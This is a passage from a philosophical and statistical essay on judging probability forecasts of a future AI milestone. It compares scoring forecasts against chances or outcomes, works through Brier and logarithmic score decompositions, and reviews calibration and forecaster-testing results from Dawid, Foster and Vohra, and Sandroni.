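They want to explain how people with different evidence can disagree. If Ana's number were about her evidence and Ben's about his, both could be right. They borrow a solution from MacFarlane's relativism, on which anyone assessing a claim about probability should call it true only if it matches the probability on their own present evidence. So Ana and Ben should each think the other is wrong, and each should reject their own earlier view once new evidence comes in.

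Suppose that a system passes M and a grader looks back in 2030. The probability of a pass on her evidence is 100%. By this standard, she should call Ana's 30% false, along with every other forecast below 100%. Ana's number is 0.7 away from the correct one, which is just its distance from the outcome. The theory may well describe how people disagree in conversation, but a grader who uses it cannot say that a forecast was right for its date.

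To say that, the grader has to hold the evidence fixed as of the forecast date and then choose which body of evidence to use. The table uses invented figures for a case where Ana overlooked some published test scores and a laboratory secretly had a finished system with an unnoticed bug.

| Evidence on 1 December 2026 | Probability of a pass that it supports | Verdict on Ana's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana had read | 30% | Correct |
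| Everything published | 40% | Somewhat low, and she could have known better |
| Everything that anyone knew | 95% | Far too low, through no fault of hers |
| Everything that anyone could have found out | 85% | Far too low, through no fault of hers |

Using only what Ana had read makes things too easy for her, because someone who had read nothing could give a careless number and still be correct. Using everything that anyone knew would hold her responsible for facts she had no way to learn, such as what was known in the secret laboratory. The published record seems the fairest choice for judging how well she did her work, since she and Ben both had access to it. Some cases are unclear, such as a paper published that morning in a language neither of them reads, but a grader could settle these with a rule.

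Determining what number the record supports is harder. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that a fixed body of evidence never supports two different probabilities for the same statement. They allow that it may support no precise probability, as with rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now. The record on M might support only a range, such as 20% to 45%. Ana would then be within the range and Ben, at 10%, would be outside it, but nobody could measure exactly how far off either was.

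### Chance as the best-informed credence

The last row of the table is close to the account of chance in *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, which says that chances are the credences of an ideal reasoner. This reasoner makes no mistakes and knows every fact that some physically feasible enquiry could establish at the time, including the secret system and the unnoticed bug.

This explains why chance counts as objective even though it is a kind of evidential probability. Ana's evidence leaves out many truths about the past, and learning one of them would usually change what her evidence supports. The ideal reasoner already has all of those truths, so adding one would change nothing. The same account explains why people should follow the chances, since the ideal reasoner has more information than they do and reasons better, and it is sensible to defer to an expert. *Deference Done Right*,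 a paper on how to match one's credences to an expert's, treats both objective chances and evidential probabilities as possible experts.

On this view, the working rule is how anyone should treat an expert whose opinion they haven't heard. Ana is sure that the ideal reasoner would say either 58% or 2%, but she can't tell which, so she averages them to get 30%. The account makes sense of her 30% as an estimate, but not as a belief that the chance is 30%.

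The account also makes it easier to believe that M has a chance, because an ideal reasoner needs only facts and sound rules of inference, not the probabilistic laws that Glynn's theory requires. But those rules may not lead to a single number, and the paper accepts that some events then have only imprecise chances. It also accepts that there may be no well-defined chance of a free agent acting one way rather than another, which matters if a board has to decide whether to submit its system.

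### Chances that are uncertain of themselves

The Principal Principle has a problem on Humean theories, because on them the chances depend partly on future events. Levinstein and Spencer (2024) illustrate this in *Bigger, Badder Bugs* with a world that contains only two tosses of a coin, where the chance of heads is simply the frequency of heads. The chance of two heads in a row is then 1/4 only if exactly one toss lands heads. Anyone who learns that this chance is 1/4 can infer that there won't be two heads, so their credence in two heads should be 0, but the Principal Principle requires 1/4. Philosophers call chances like these "modest" because they leave open that the chances are something else.

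*Correcting the guide to objective chance* (Hall 1994) is one source of a repair called the New Principle, which Lewis adopted the same year. Under this principle, people should match their credence to what the chance would be given the information about the chances themselves. In the two-toss world, the chance of two heads, given that exactly one toss lands heads, is 0, which is the right answer. Lewis was uneasy about the change and, according to *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* (Vranas 2004), still regarded the original principle as "the key to our concept of chance". Vranas argues that the original principle can be kept.

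Levinstein and Spencer think that the New Principle is too weak, because it permits chances that nobody could use as a guide. For example, it permits a situation with two possible worlds, each of which has a 10% chance if it is the actual world and a 90% chance if it isn't. Evidence that one of these worlds has a low chance is then evidence that it is the actual one, so people who want it to be actual should hope that its chance is low.

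In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) proposes a stronger rule, the Trust Principle, and defends it by considering how accurate people should expect the chances to be. Under its simplest form, someone who learns that the chance of an event is at least *x* should have a credence of at least *x* in that event. The principle rules out the two perverse worlds but still allows modest chances.

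Humeans may be unable to accept even the Trust Principle. Levinstein and Spencer consider six tosses and the event that exactly two or exactly four of them land heads. If chances are frequencies, the chance of this event is about 47% when three tosses land heads, about 41% when two or four do, and lower otherwise. Someone who learns that the chance is at least 45% can infer that exactly three tosses land heads, so the event won't happen. The Trust Principle requires a credence of at least 45%, but the right credence is 0. Levinstein and Spencer extend the argument to other Humean theories with some further assumptions. Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?* that the original principle might not contradict Humeanism after all, so Humeans may not need to revise it.

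The working rule follows from the Principal Principle, but Levinstein and Spencer show that it doesn't follow even from the strongest of the trust principles they discuss. In their example, someone is 50% confident of an event and thinks that its chance is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. The expected chance is 55%, five percentage points above the person's confidence, so the rule fails.

That gap arises because the example contains only two possible worlds, and learning the chance reveals which one is actual. Even on a Humean theory, a few years of AI research hardly affect the overall pattern, so learning the chance of a pass of M would tell Ana almost nothing more about the result. She can therefore still average 58% and 2% to get 30%.

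## Should a forecast be measured against the chance or the outcome?

Ana reached 30% by averaging the two chances she considers possible, 58% and 2%. A grader could measure how close her number was to the chance on the forecast date or to the outcome by the deadline. Philosophers disagree in much the same way about what makes a credence good.

### Two ideals

The blog post *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* names the two positions after James M. Joyce and Alan Hájek. Joyce's thesis is that the ideal credence is 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. His measure of inaccuracy, which Williams adapted for his argument about future contingents, relies on this thesis. Hájek's thesis is that the ideal credence in a proposition is its chance. He defends it by analogy, arguing that credences aim at chance as full beliefs aim at truth.

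According to Joyce's thesis, only a forecast of 100% or 0% could be perfect, so Ana's 30% falls short whatever happens. According to Hájek's thesis, her 30% is perfect if the chance of a pass is 30%. Outcome scoring fits naturally with Joyce's thesis, and chance scoring with Hájek's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes another possible ideal, that credences should match frequencies. A credence of 0.2 meets this ideal if one-fifth of the propositions of that kind are true. For test M, this again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Defenders of the ideal treat that choice as part of the forecaster's state of mind, so it gives a grader no independent standard.

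### Measuring the distance from the chance

Joyce had shown that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, there are other credences that obey those laws and are closer to the truth however things turn out. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2012), in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, put chances in place of truth values in this argument. His version has three premises:

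1. Credences are better the closer they are to the chances.
2. It is irrational to have certain credences if others are sure to be better and nothing is sure to beat those.
3. If someone's credence differs from their average of the possible chances, there are other credences that are closer to the chances whatever the chances are.

It follows that people should set their credences by averaging the possible chances, as in Ana's working rule. The philosopher Jenann Ismael proposed this rule as a version of the Principal Principle.

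The third premise is a mathematical result. To illustrate it, suppose a forecaster is 50% confident that the chance of a pass is 58% and 50% confident that it is 2%. The average of these chances is 30%, but the forecaster is 40% confident of a pass. If the statement "The chance of a pass is 58%" is true, the ideal credences are 1 in that statement and 0.58 in "A system will pass by the deadline". If it is false, they are 0 and 0.02.

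| Credences in the two statements | Total squared distance if the chance is 58% | Total squared distance if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.282 | 0.394 |
| 0.54 and 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.383 |

The second pair follows the working rule, because someone who is 54% confident of the higher chance should be about 32% confident of a pass. It is also closer to the ideal in both columns, and the forecaster can see this without knowing which chance is the real one.

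The example assumes that if the chance is 58%, the chance that it is 58% is 100%. As the blog post explains, Pettigrew's argument supports Lewis's original principle only under this assumption. If the chances are "modest", meaning that they leave open what the chances are, the argument still supports Ismael's averaging rule, provided that the probability each possible set of chances gives an event equals the event's expected chance, calculated from that same set. Levinstein and Spencer's two-world counterexample to the working rule doesn't meet that condition.

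### Why Pettigrew went back to truth

A year later Pettigrew gave up the premise that credences should be close to the chances. *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle* (2013) keeps Joyce's thesis instead, and claims that this makes its argument better.

Pettigrew had come to think that chance was the wrong ideal for a veritist, someone who holds that accuracy is the only thing that makes a credence valuable in itself. In *Chance, Credence and Circles*, Fabrizio Cariani says that Pettigrew regards the chances in a world as "information-losing summaries of the truths" in it. Suppose a coin lands heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses. The statement that the chance of heads was 50% leaves out which tosses landed heads, so a veritist would rather have credences that match a full list of the results.

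The word "summaries" fits Humean theories better than propensity theories, because a disposition to produce heads isn't a summary of any results. But even if chances are propensities, knowing them isn't enough to know which tosses land heads, so a veritist would still prefer the truth.

The difficulty with going back to measuring forecasts against the truth is that ordinary dominance no longer rules out ignoring the chances. *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of someone who knows that Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency is between 70% and 90%, but is 98% confident that she will win. If she wins, 98% is closer to the truth than any number in that range, so no number in the range is sure to do better.

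Pettigrew therefore uses a stronger rule, Chance Dominance. An option is irrational if another has a better expected result under every possible set of chances. As with ordinary dominance, the other option must not itself be dominated in this way. He gives the example of a £1 bet that pays £2 if a coin lands heads, where you know the chance of heads is at least 60%. The expected payout is at least £1.20 for every chance you consider possible, so you should take the bet.

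The same reasoning applies to the Clinton forecast. If her chance is 90%, a credence of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.090, and a credence of 98% has one of 0.096. If her chance is 70%, the scores are 0.250 and 0.288. A credence of 90% also has the lower expected score for every chance in between. The person who says 98% is therefore irrational under Chance Dominance, even though 98% might turn out to be closer to the truth.

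### The identity that joins the two standards

Pettigrew's two arguments lead to the same rule because whichever of two forecasts is closer to the chance always has the smaller expected distance from the outcome. A few lines of algebra show why this holds for a single forecast.

Write *f* for the forecast, *p* for the chance of a pass on the forecast date, and *X* for the outcome, which is 1 with chance *p* and 0 otherwise. The distance from forecast to outcome splits into two parts:

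*f* − *X* = (*f* − *p*) + (*p* − *X*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*f* − *X*)² = (*f* − *p*)² + 2(*f* − *p*)(*p* − *X*) + (*p* − *X*)²

Now take the expected value, E, which is the average over the two outcomes weighted by their chances. The expected value of *X* is *p*, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). So

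E[(*f* − *X*)²] = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the score Ana would get under chance scoring. The second term doesn't contain *f*, so no forecast can change it. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance, and it is zero when the chance is 0% or 100%.

More generally, for any proper scoring rule where lower is better, the expected score is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) explains that the entropy is the ideal forecast's expected score, and the divergence is how much higher another forecast's expected score is. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the divergence for the Brier score as the squared distance between the forecast and the event's true probability, which matches the identity above.

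For the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, the equation is

−[*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)] = [*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))] + [−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The first bracket on the right is the relative entropy, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) calls the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero only when *f* = *p*. The second bracket is the Shannon entropy, which again doesn't depend on the forecast. Because the logarithms are natural, both are in units called nats.

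Suppose that the chance of a pass is 30%, so that Ana's forecast matches it exactly.

| | Loss from missing the chance | Loss no forecast can avoid | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (30%), Brier | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben (10%), Brier | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Ana (30%), logarithmic | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Ben (10%), logarithmic | 0.154 | 0.611 | 0.765 |

Ben's 10% forecast worsens his expected score by 0.04 under the Brier rule and by about 0.154 nats under the logarithmic rule, and this is his entire expected disadvantage. Someone who knew the chance and wanted the best expected score would report the chance, whether the grader used chances or outcomes.

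Even a grader who knew the chance would have to choose how to measure a forecast's distance from it. At a chance of 20%, Ana and Ben tie on squared distance, but Ana's relative entropy would be 0.026 nats and Ben's 0.044, so Ana would score better on that measure. Scoring against the chance therefore doesn't remove the disagreement between the Brier and logarithmic rules over forecasts near zero.

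### The best report when the chance is unknown

The two standards also recommend the same report to a forecaster who doesn't know the chance. Let *Q* be the unknown chance and *m* its average, weighted by the forecaster's confidence in each possible value. The same algebra gives

E[(*f* − *Q*)²] = (*f* − *m*)² + Var(*Q*)

where Var(*Q*), the variance, is the average squared distance of the possible chances from *m*. Only the first term depends on *f*, so the best report is *m*. For Ana, *m* is 0.30. Each of her possible chances is 0.28 away from that, so the variance is 0.28², or 0.0784.

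| Report | Expected squared distance from the chance | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute distance from the chance | Expected absolute distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1684 | 0.3000 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 2% | 0.1568 | 0.2884 | 0.28 | 0.308 |
| 10% | 0.1184 | 0.2500 | 0.28 | 0.340 |
| 30% | 0.0784 | 0.2100 | 0.28 | 0.420 |
| 58% | 0.1568 | 0.2884 | 0.28 | 0.532 |

The expected Brier score is 0.1316 higher than the expected squared distance from the chance in every row, so both are lowest at 30%. Ana's expected Brier score of 0.21 consists of 0.0784 for not knowing the chance and 0.1316 for the uncertainty that would remain if she knew it. She could get rid of the 0.0784 by finding out whether current methods are good enough for M.

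So Ana should report 30% under chance scoring, even though she is certain the chance is not 30%. On Hájek's thesis, she knows her credence isn't ideal, but no other report has a better expected score.

Absolute distance, which doesn't square the gap, lacks this property. In the table, every report from 2% to 58% does equally well on it. If Ana became slightly more confident of 58% than of 2%, her best report would jump to 58%. If absolute distance were measured from the outcome instead, her best report would be 0%. So chance scoring also needs a carefully chosen rule to reward people for reporting their actual credences.

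### Does the argument for following chance go in a circle?

The two standards agree only if the forecaster follows the working rule. Cariani gives the example of Steph, who doesn't. He is certain that a basketball player, Diana, has a 40% chance of making her next shot, but he is 90% confident that she will make it.

If Steph uses his own credence to compare forecasts, he expects a Brier score of 0.09 from reporting 90% and 0.34 from reporting 40%. If he uses the chance, the expected scores are 0.49 and 0.24. Chance Dominance requires him to use the chance. The obvious justification is the Principal Principle, but Pettigrew can't assume it because it is the conclusion he wants to establish.

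Cariani distinguishes two ways an argument can be circular. It might need its own conclusion to justify one of its premises, or it might rely on a premise so close to the conclusion that nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept it. He thinks Pettigrew has dealt at most with the first problem, by arguing that Chance Dominance is more general and less substantive than the principles someone might try to derive it from.

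Cariani presses the second. Most decision theorists think that people should choose the option with the highest expected value by their own credences. This rule assumes that credences obey the laws of probability, so decision theorists have a good reason to set it aside when arguing that credences should obey those laws. Cariani sees no similar reason to set it aside for Steph, except wanting to reach the Principal Principle.

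He also thinks that Chance Dominance proves too much. Under the Principal Principle, Steph's two attitudes don't fit together, but that leaves open which one he should change. Steph might have been wrong to be so certain about the 40%, yet Chance Dominance requires him to prefer the 40% credence to his own. The result depends on which chances count as "possible". If they are the ones compatible with a person's evidence, Margot breaks the rule too. She has misread her evidence and is certain of the wrong chance, but she hasn't broken the Principal Principle, because her credences match that chance perfectly.

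Joyce similarly objects that the only legitimate way to justify Chance Dominance is to derive it from the Principal Principle and the rule about expected value. Pettigrew replies that the same complaint applies to ordinary dominance in Joyce's own argument. The rule about expected value gives clear advice only to people whose credences already obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 90% confident of rain, but only 10% confident of rain with Theresa May as prime minister and 10% confident of rain without her. Whether they should take an umbrella depends on whether they use the 90% or the 20% they get by adding the other two figures.

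Pettigrew also argues that Chance Dominance is more basic than the Principal Principle, because it applies even to people who have no credences. He holds that it "sits at normative bedrock", and concedes that he has no answer for a sceptic who asks why anyone should care about expectations calculated from the chances. He could point out that people who ignore the chances have a chance of 1 of ending up worse off in the long run, but the sceptic could ask why that should matter too.

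The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports a different worry, raised by Christopher Meacham, that the decision rules in the various accuracy arguments may be incompatible.

Pettigrew's reply to Joyce is fair, but it doesn't answer Cariani's second objection, since someone who doubts that chance should guide credence will also doubt Chance Dominance. The 2012 argument wouldn't persuade that person either, because it starts from Hájek's thesis. This matters less for scoring, because the identity is algebra about averages and holds whether or not anyone ought to follow the chances.

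### Luck and being right

The two standards can rank the same forecasts differently. If the chance of a pass is 30%, Ana's forecast is exactly right by the chance standard and Ben's is 20 points off. But there is a 70% chance that no system passes, and then Ben gets the better Brier score. Ana's expected advantage of 0.04 is an average over both possible outcomes, and M will have only one. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that forecasters don't usually see repeated outcomes from one fixed distribution.

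Luck can also reverse the order when one forecaster is much further from the chance. In the secret laboratory case, the chance of a pass is 95%. Suppose that in January 2027 lightning starts a fire that destroys the finished system, the laboratory gives up, and nobody else passes M in time. Ben then does better than Ana under outcome scoring, with 0.01 to her 0.09, but much worse under chance scoring, with 0.72 to her 0.42.

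Outcome scoring can also misrank people who forecast different questions. Someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event with a 2% chance has a better expected score, 0.026, despite overestimating the chance fivefold. Chance scoring ranks them correctly, with scores of 0 and 0.0064. When people answer the same question, outcome scoring doesn't have this bias, because the unavoidable part of the expected score is the same for everyone.

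"Ana was right" also means something different under each standard. On the chance standard, she was right if the chance on 1 December 2026 was 30%, and nothing that happens afterwards can change this. On the outcome standard, her 30% could be closer to the result than another forecast but never exactly right, and nobody can say which forecast was closer until the result is known.

### The case for chance

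Open-future theorists have a reason to choose the chance standard. Ramiro Caso's *Vindicating Chance* (2016) defends Hájek's thesis for people who think the future is open and chances are basic features of the world. On that view, P has no truth value yet on the forecast date, but a pass already has a chance that a credence can match.

Caso imagines a crowd of "super-asserters", one for each possible future, each of whom asserts a complete description of that future. Events refute more and more of them until, at the end of history or once no chance events remain, only the one who got everything right is left. Caso rejects the idea that this one was right all along and nobody could tell, because it assumes that one future was already going to happen. He accepts that people can look back and say that a prediction was right, but he thinks they go wrong if they infer that there was already a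 fact about which prediction was correct when it was made.

Humeans can't use this defence. Caso argues that they need a single actual future, because they hold that chances depend partly on later events. On their view, statements about the future are already true or false, so they have no reason to replace truth with chance as the ideal.

Even if we accept an open future, the argument seems to support less than Caso wants. He allows retrospective assessments, and a score at the deadline is one. His argument counts against saying in 2027 that Ben has already made the better forecast, but a grader in 2030 doesn't need to say that. Caso also says the chances "get it right" on the day in the sense that they are exactly correct about the chances. Someone who thinks Ana was forecasting a pass, not the chance of a pass, will want to know why that is the relevant kind of correctness.

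A simpler reason to prefer chance is that measuring forecasts against outcomes can reward luck. Suppose someone is certain, for no reason, that a fair coin will land heads, and it does. On Joyce's thesis, their credence was perfect, while a credence of 50% was not. It seems wrong to count a reckless guess as ideal but not a careful judgment.

Defenders of Joyce's thesis can answer that the guess was accurate but irrational. Pettigrew separates the two, treating accuracy as closeness to the truth and rationality as a matter of choosing well without knowing the truth. By Chance Dominance, being certain of heads was irrational because 50% had a better expected score given the chances.

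### The case for outcomes

People usually want forecasts because they care about what will happen. A company that prepares for a system that can pass M wastes its money if none arrives, even if the chance was once 95%. The chance is valuable to the company mainly because no other number has a better expected score when the company can't know the outcome. Joyce's thesis can explain this value with the identity, whereas Hájek's thesis makes matching the chance a goal in itself.

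Lewis's exception for inadmissible evidence supports the same conclusion. Imagine that in December 2026 Ana gets a perfectly reliable crystal ball, which shows a system passing M in October 2029. The chance of a pass, as of December 2026, might still be 30%. On Hájek's thesis, the ideal credence would then still be 30%, so Ana would make her forecast worse by raising it to nearly 100%. That is very hard to believe, and the Principal Principle doesn't require her to stay at 30%, because the crystal ball gives her evidence about the outcome that doesn't come through the chance. If the aim is to get the outcome right, it is obvious why she should stop matching her credence to the chance once she has better evidence.

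People who hold Joyce's thesis already accept chance as a guide to the outcome, so Hájek's defenders would not rebut them by answering that nobody can see the future and that real forecasters could have no better guide than the chance.

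## Can outcomes show that a claimed chance was correct?

Chance scoring needs a figure for the chance on the forecast date, which a grader can't work out from the outcome of a single event. Any forecast other than 0% or 100% is compatible with either result. Outcomes across many events can expose bad forecasters and help rank good ones, but they still don't reveal the chance of any particular event.

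### How many questions would it take?

If the chance of a pass is 30%, Ana's forecast is exactly right, but Ben still has a 70% chance of getting the better Brier score on test M. Now suppose they also forecast many other independent events, each with a 30% chance. Ana always says 30% and Ben always says 10%.

Ana's expected lead is again 0.04 per question. On any one question she either gains 0.32 on Ben or loses 0.08 to him. These two results are 0.40 apart, which makes their standard deviation 0.40 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.183. Dividing this by √*n* gives the standard error after *n* questions, which is the typical effect of luck on Ana's average lead. For 0.04 to be two standard errors from zero, they need

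*n* = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

questions.

| Questions | Ana ahead | Tie | Ben ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 84 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

After 84 questions, Ana will almost certainly be ahead, but her measured lead will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, which may not satisfy a careful grader. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 170 questions.

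AI milestones are also unlikely to be independent, because a chip shortage, a slump in investment or a better training method would affect many of them at once. If every pair of outcomes has correlation *r*, then *n* questions tell the grader as much about Ana's average lead as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 84 questions are worth 84/17.6, or about five. Adding more questions hardly helps, because at that correlation the figure can never rise above five. Five independent questions leave a standard error of 0.082, which is twice Ana's expected lead. She could be right about every chance and have no way to prove it.

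### Calibration

Graders who don't know the chances often check a forecaster's calibration instead. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and the same goes for every other number they use. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the subject, give the usual measure:

*C* = Σₚ (*ρ*ₚ − *p*)² × *n*ₚ/*n*

Here *n*ₚ is the number of times the forecaster said *p*, *ρ*ₚ is the share of those events that happened, and *n* is the total number of forecasts. A lower score is better. Suppose Ana gives 60 events a 30% chance and 21 of them happen, and gives 40 events an 80% chance and 30 of them happen. She is five points off in each group, so her score is 0.05², or 0.0025.

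Calibration is only one component of the average Brier score, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very useful. If it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one is miscalibrated by ten percentage points at both levels, but gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.01.

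In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid makes the check stricter in steps. A grader who looks only at every second day will catch the forecaster who always says 50%. A stricter grader can pick days using anything the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Forecasters have to accept these checks because their own probabilities imply that they are certain to pass each one in the long run. Failing a check therefore discredits the forecasts without the grader having to assume that true chances exist.

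Dawid's argument applies when the events are independent, given what the forecaster knows about each, or when the forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast. A batch of AI forecasts made on a single day meets neither condition. In an extreme case, 84 milestones might all depend on one breakthrough that has a 30% chance. A forecaster who gives each milestone a 30% chance is exactly right, but will look badly calibrated because either all 84 will happen or none will.

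### One event, many groups

Good calibration doesn't show that the individual numbers were right. Suppose Ana says 30% on 100 questions, and the chance is really 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest. About 30 of the events will happen, as she predicted, although every one of her forecasts was 20 percentage points off. A grader who could separate the two halves would notice the error, but couldn't rule out that the chances also varied within each half.

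Dawid illustrates the problem with Karl, a student about to take a Statistics exam. In one invented set of figures, Karl fails 10% of his other exams, 60% of the other students fail Statistics, and Karl would fail 35% of the time if he took Statistics repeatedly. Each frequency is a sensible guide to Karl's risk of failing for someone who knows nothing else. The frequencies differ because they are based on different information, and it is far from obvious how to combine them into Karl's "true" risk.

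As with the classes of earlier tests for M, narrowing the group doesn't solve this, because no one else matches Karl perfectly. Dawid knows of little evidence that the frequency stabilizes as the group gets smaller.

Another of his examples shows that even endless repetition may not reveal the chance at a given date. An urn contains one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps going. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. Over many draws the share of reds approaches a limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the limit is 0.9, the chance on the first draw was still 1/2, but early draws of red raised the later chances. AI laboratories may be similar, because early successes bring in money and staff, so a laboratory's eventual success rate could be a poor guide to its chances at the start.

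*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a related point about algorithms that give people risk scores. It argues that a probabilistic fact about a group doesn't bear on someone's own probability merely because that person belongs to the group. Some writers infer that if a score is calibrated within each of two groups, it means the same thing for an individual from either group, but the paper argues that they haven't justified this step from the group to the individual.

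Dawid does find one way to get from groups to individual numbers. He considers forecasts that use only a fixed body of information, *H*, and requires them to be calibrated on every subset a grader could pick out using *H*. Any two series of forecasts that meet this requirement must converge on each other. So in the long run *H* determines the right numbers, if any forecasts meet the requirement.

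This doesn't settle whether Ana's forecast was correct. Someone could typically change the numbers for any finite set of events, including a pass of M, and the whole series would still meet the requirement. The right numbers also depend on *H*, so a forecaster with more information should usually give different ones. And no general method can guarantee forecasts that are calibrated in this strict sense.

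Dawid accepts testing forecasters on their records, but he says they should "definitely *not*" be judged on how well they estimate objective individual risks. Nobody knows what those risks are, and he thinks "there are no such things". People who believe in propensities will say that the risks do exist, but they can't observe them either.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can also become well calibrated without knowing how the events come about. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that this is possible for any sequence of outcomes if the forecaster can choose forecasts partly at random.

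The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who controls the weather and can predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster would then always be badly wrong. If the forecaster randomises, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing exactly what the forecast will be.

The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey treats forecasting as a game against this opponent, in which the forecaster's loss is the calibration score:

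1. Suppose that the opponent first commits to a way of generating the weather, perhaps a random one, and the forecaster learns what it is. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and round it to, say, the nearest 1%. Over a long enough run, this makes the loss very small.
2. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a finite game like this, it doesn't matter who commits first, as long as both sides can randomise.
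3. So the forecaster has a single random strategy that keeps the expected loss very small whatever the opponent does, and can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this from calibration to a much wider class of tests. His theorem, as Foster and Vohra set it out, concerns a tester who sees only the forecasts and outcomes and must give a verdict after a fixed number of periods. Anyone who states the correct probabilities must pass with high probability, such as 95%, whatever process generates the outcomes. The forecaster knows the test and may randomise. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process then has a strategy that passes with at least 95% probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

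A one-question test shows part of the reason. If the chance really was 30% and the grader failed Ana's 30% forecast whenever no system passed M, the grader would fail a correct forecast 70% of the time. To avoid failing correct forecasters, the grader has to pass almost everybody. Longer tests are less obviously lenient, but the grader still has to pass a correct forecaster whatever process produces the outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests.

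Proper scoring rules also can't show that a claimed chance was correct, because the grader doesn't know the best achievable score. For the logarithmic score, it depends on the entropy, the part of the expected score that no forecast can change. The best achievable Brier score also depends on the unknown chances. If Ana says 30% on 100 questions and 30 of the events happen, her average Brier score is 0.21. That is the best anyone could expect if every chance was 30%. If half the chances were 10% and half were 50%, a forecaster who knew them could expect 0.17. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster against an unknown process.

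Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that a test can avoid this only by using predictions that depend on data not yet available. Ana would have to state in advance the probability she would give M if the best system came within two points next year, the probability she would give it otherwise, and so on for every possible course of events.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2009) describes a test in which the forecaster must submit a complete theory of this kind at the start. Correct theories pass with probability 1, and every random strategy fails on some sequences. This protection is limited because the sequences on which a strategy fails form a "large" set only in a topological sense, so they need not be probable. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can still choose a strategy that is very unlikely to fail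 if one of them generates the data.

Other ways to avoid the problem relax different assumptions. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues 2012) restricts the forecaster to theories that can be learned from data and that eventually yield stable predictions. The forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely, and the tester checks those predictions. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small probability, by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. Foster and Vohra say that an ignorant forecaster could pass one simple test only by factoring large numbers, which probably can't be done efficiently.

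These theorems are a good reason not to treat a calibration chart as proof of knowledge. They seem less worrying for long-range AI forecasts, because the strategy for staying calibrated relies on feedback. Someone who forecasts 50 milestones on one day can't adjust the later forecasts after seeing the earlier results. But correlated outcomes can make such a forecaster look miscalibrated even if every stated chance was correct.

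### Comparing two forecasters

Tests work better if the grader has two forecasters and needs to know only which is better informed. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart 2008), the grader checks the outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, one economist may repeatedly put the probability of a rise in unemployment at 40% while another puts it at 30%. If unemployment rises in 62 of 200 such periods, the frequency is 31%, and the economist who said 40% fails. Either economist might have looked well calibrated if tested alone, but the frequency in these periods can't match both forecasts.

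Feinberg and Stewart call this cross-calibration. They prove that a true expert, who knows the correct probabilities, is certain to pass in the long run whatever the rivals do. A false expert facing a true one can pass only by making nearly the same forecasts from some point on. A given strategy will match the true expert in this way only for a topologically small set of processes.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* uses a test that is easier to apply. For each forecaster, the grader multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, then favours the forecaster with the larger product. If one forecaster is informed, the test can identify them to any desired precision within a fixed time. It doesn't need predictions about things that never happened.

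For Ana and Ben, each event that happens multiplies the odds in Ana's favour by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After ten questions with three events, the odds favour Ana by about 4.6 to 1. M alone would give odds of 3 to 1 for Ana if it happened, or 9 to 7 for Ben if it didn't. With evidence that weak, it makes sense to allow a verdict of "undecided", as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) does. Like this calculation, *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) uses a likelihood ratio to compare two experts.

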